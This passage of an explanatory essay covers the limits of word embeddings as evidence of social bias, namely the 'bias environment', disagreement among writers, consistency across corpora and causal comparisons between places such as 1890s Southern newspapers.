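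Durrheim and colleagues instead argue that embeddings measure the "bias environment" in which people think and act. An embedding they trained on South African newspaper articles placed *foreigners* near words for violence, xenophobia and illegality, and not near *exotic*, *travel* or *food*. Readers of those papers read about foreigners in these contexts, whatever the journalists privately believed. This approach avoids having to infer beliefs from text, but it depends on what people actually read. A collection with one copy of each book is therefore a poor record of anybody's environment, because it counts each book once however many people read it.

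Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, examines three premises about meaning that embeddings inherit from structural linguistics: that words get their meaning from their relations to other words, that these relations form a coherent system, and that researchers can study the system as if it were fixed. Critics have disputed all three for decades. Arseniev-Koehler, who also worked on the *School, Studying, and Smarts* study, argues that embeddings are open to some of the old criticisms and offer new answers to others.

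Disagreement among writers matters most in historical comparisons. An embedding gives *nurse* one position even if writers disagree about nurses. If half of a decade's text would give an occupation a score of +0.05 and the other half −0.05, the combined score will be near zero, much as it would be if nobody associated the job with either gender. A falling score could therefore reflect growing disagreement rather than a fading stereotype, which is the usual interpretation. Training separate embeddings for different groups of writers, or for newspapers with different politics, would distinguish the two if each group left enough text.

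The best evidence for a shared culture is agreement between very different kinds of language. *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* trained embeddings on more than 65 million words from conversations, books, films and television, meant for children or adults. Gender stereotypes, such as the association of men with work and women with home, appeared consistently in all of them, so they are unlikely to be peculiar to print. This consistency does not show that stereotypes change at the same time in print and in speech, which a historian would have to assume to read a decade's books as a record of its conversations.

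### From a change to its cause

Broadstreet's advice is "Never trust a time series." A single trend line is weak evidence of what caused a change, because many other things change at the same time, as they did in the 1970s.

Comparisons between places can give better evidence. Broadstreet describes research by Sebastian Ottinger and Max Winkler on newspapers in the American South. In the 1890s the Populist Party, which had both Black and White supporters, threatened the planters who controlled the Democratic Party. After the 1892 election, newspapers affiliated with the Democrats printed more stories designed to stir up hatred of Black people, but other newspapers did not. A general rise in racism would presumably have shown up in the other papers too, so the pattern points to a political motive. The stories also seem to have raised the Democratic vote in later elections.

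The order of events in this example was also the reverse of what is usually inferred. The text changed first, because some publishers wanted it to, and opinion followed. A historian who saw only the rise in hostile language might have concluded that Southerners had become more racist and that the newspapers reflected it.

Researchers could study the effect of the women's movement by training embeddings on local newspapers and comparing cities where activists organised early with cities where they organised late. If bias scores changed first in the early cities, and only after organising began there, that would be much stronger evidence of a causal effect than a break in a national series. The local papers would need enough text to produce stable vectors, and word frequencies would have to be comparable between cities. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* compares states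 and countries using only tweets from 2018, so it can show where associations differ but not what changed them.
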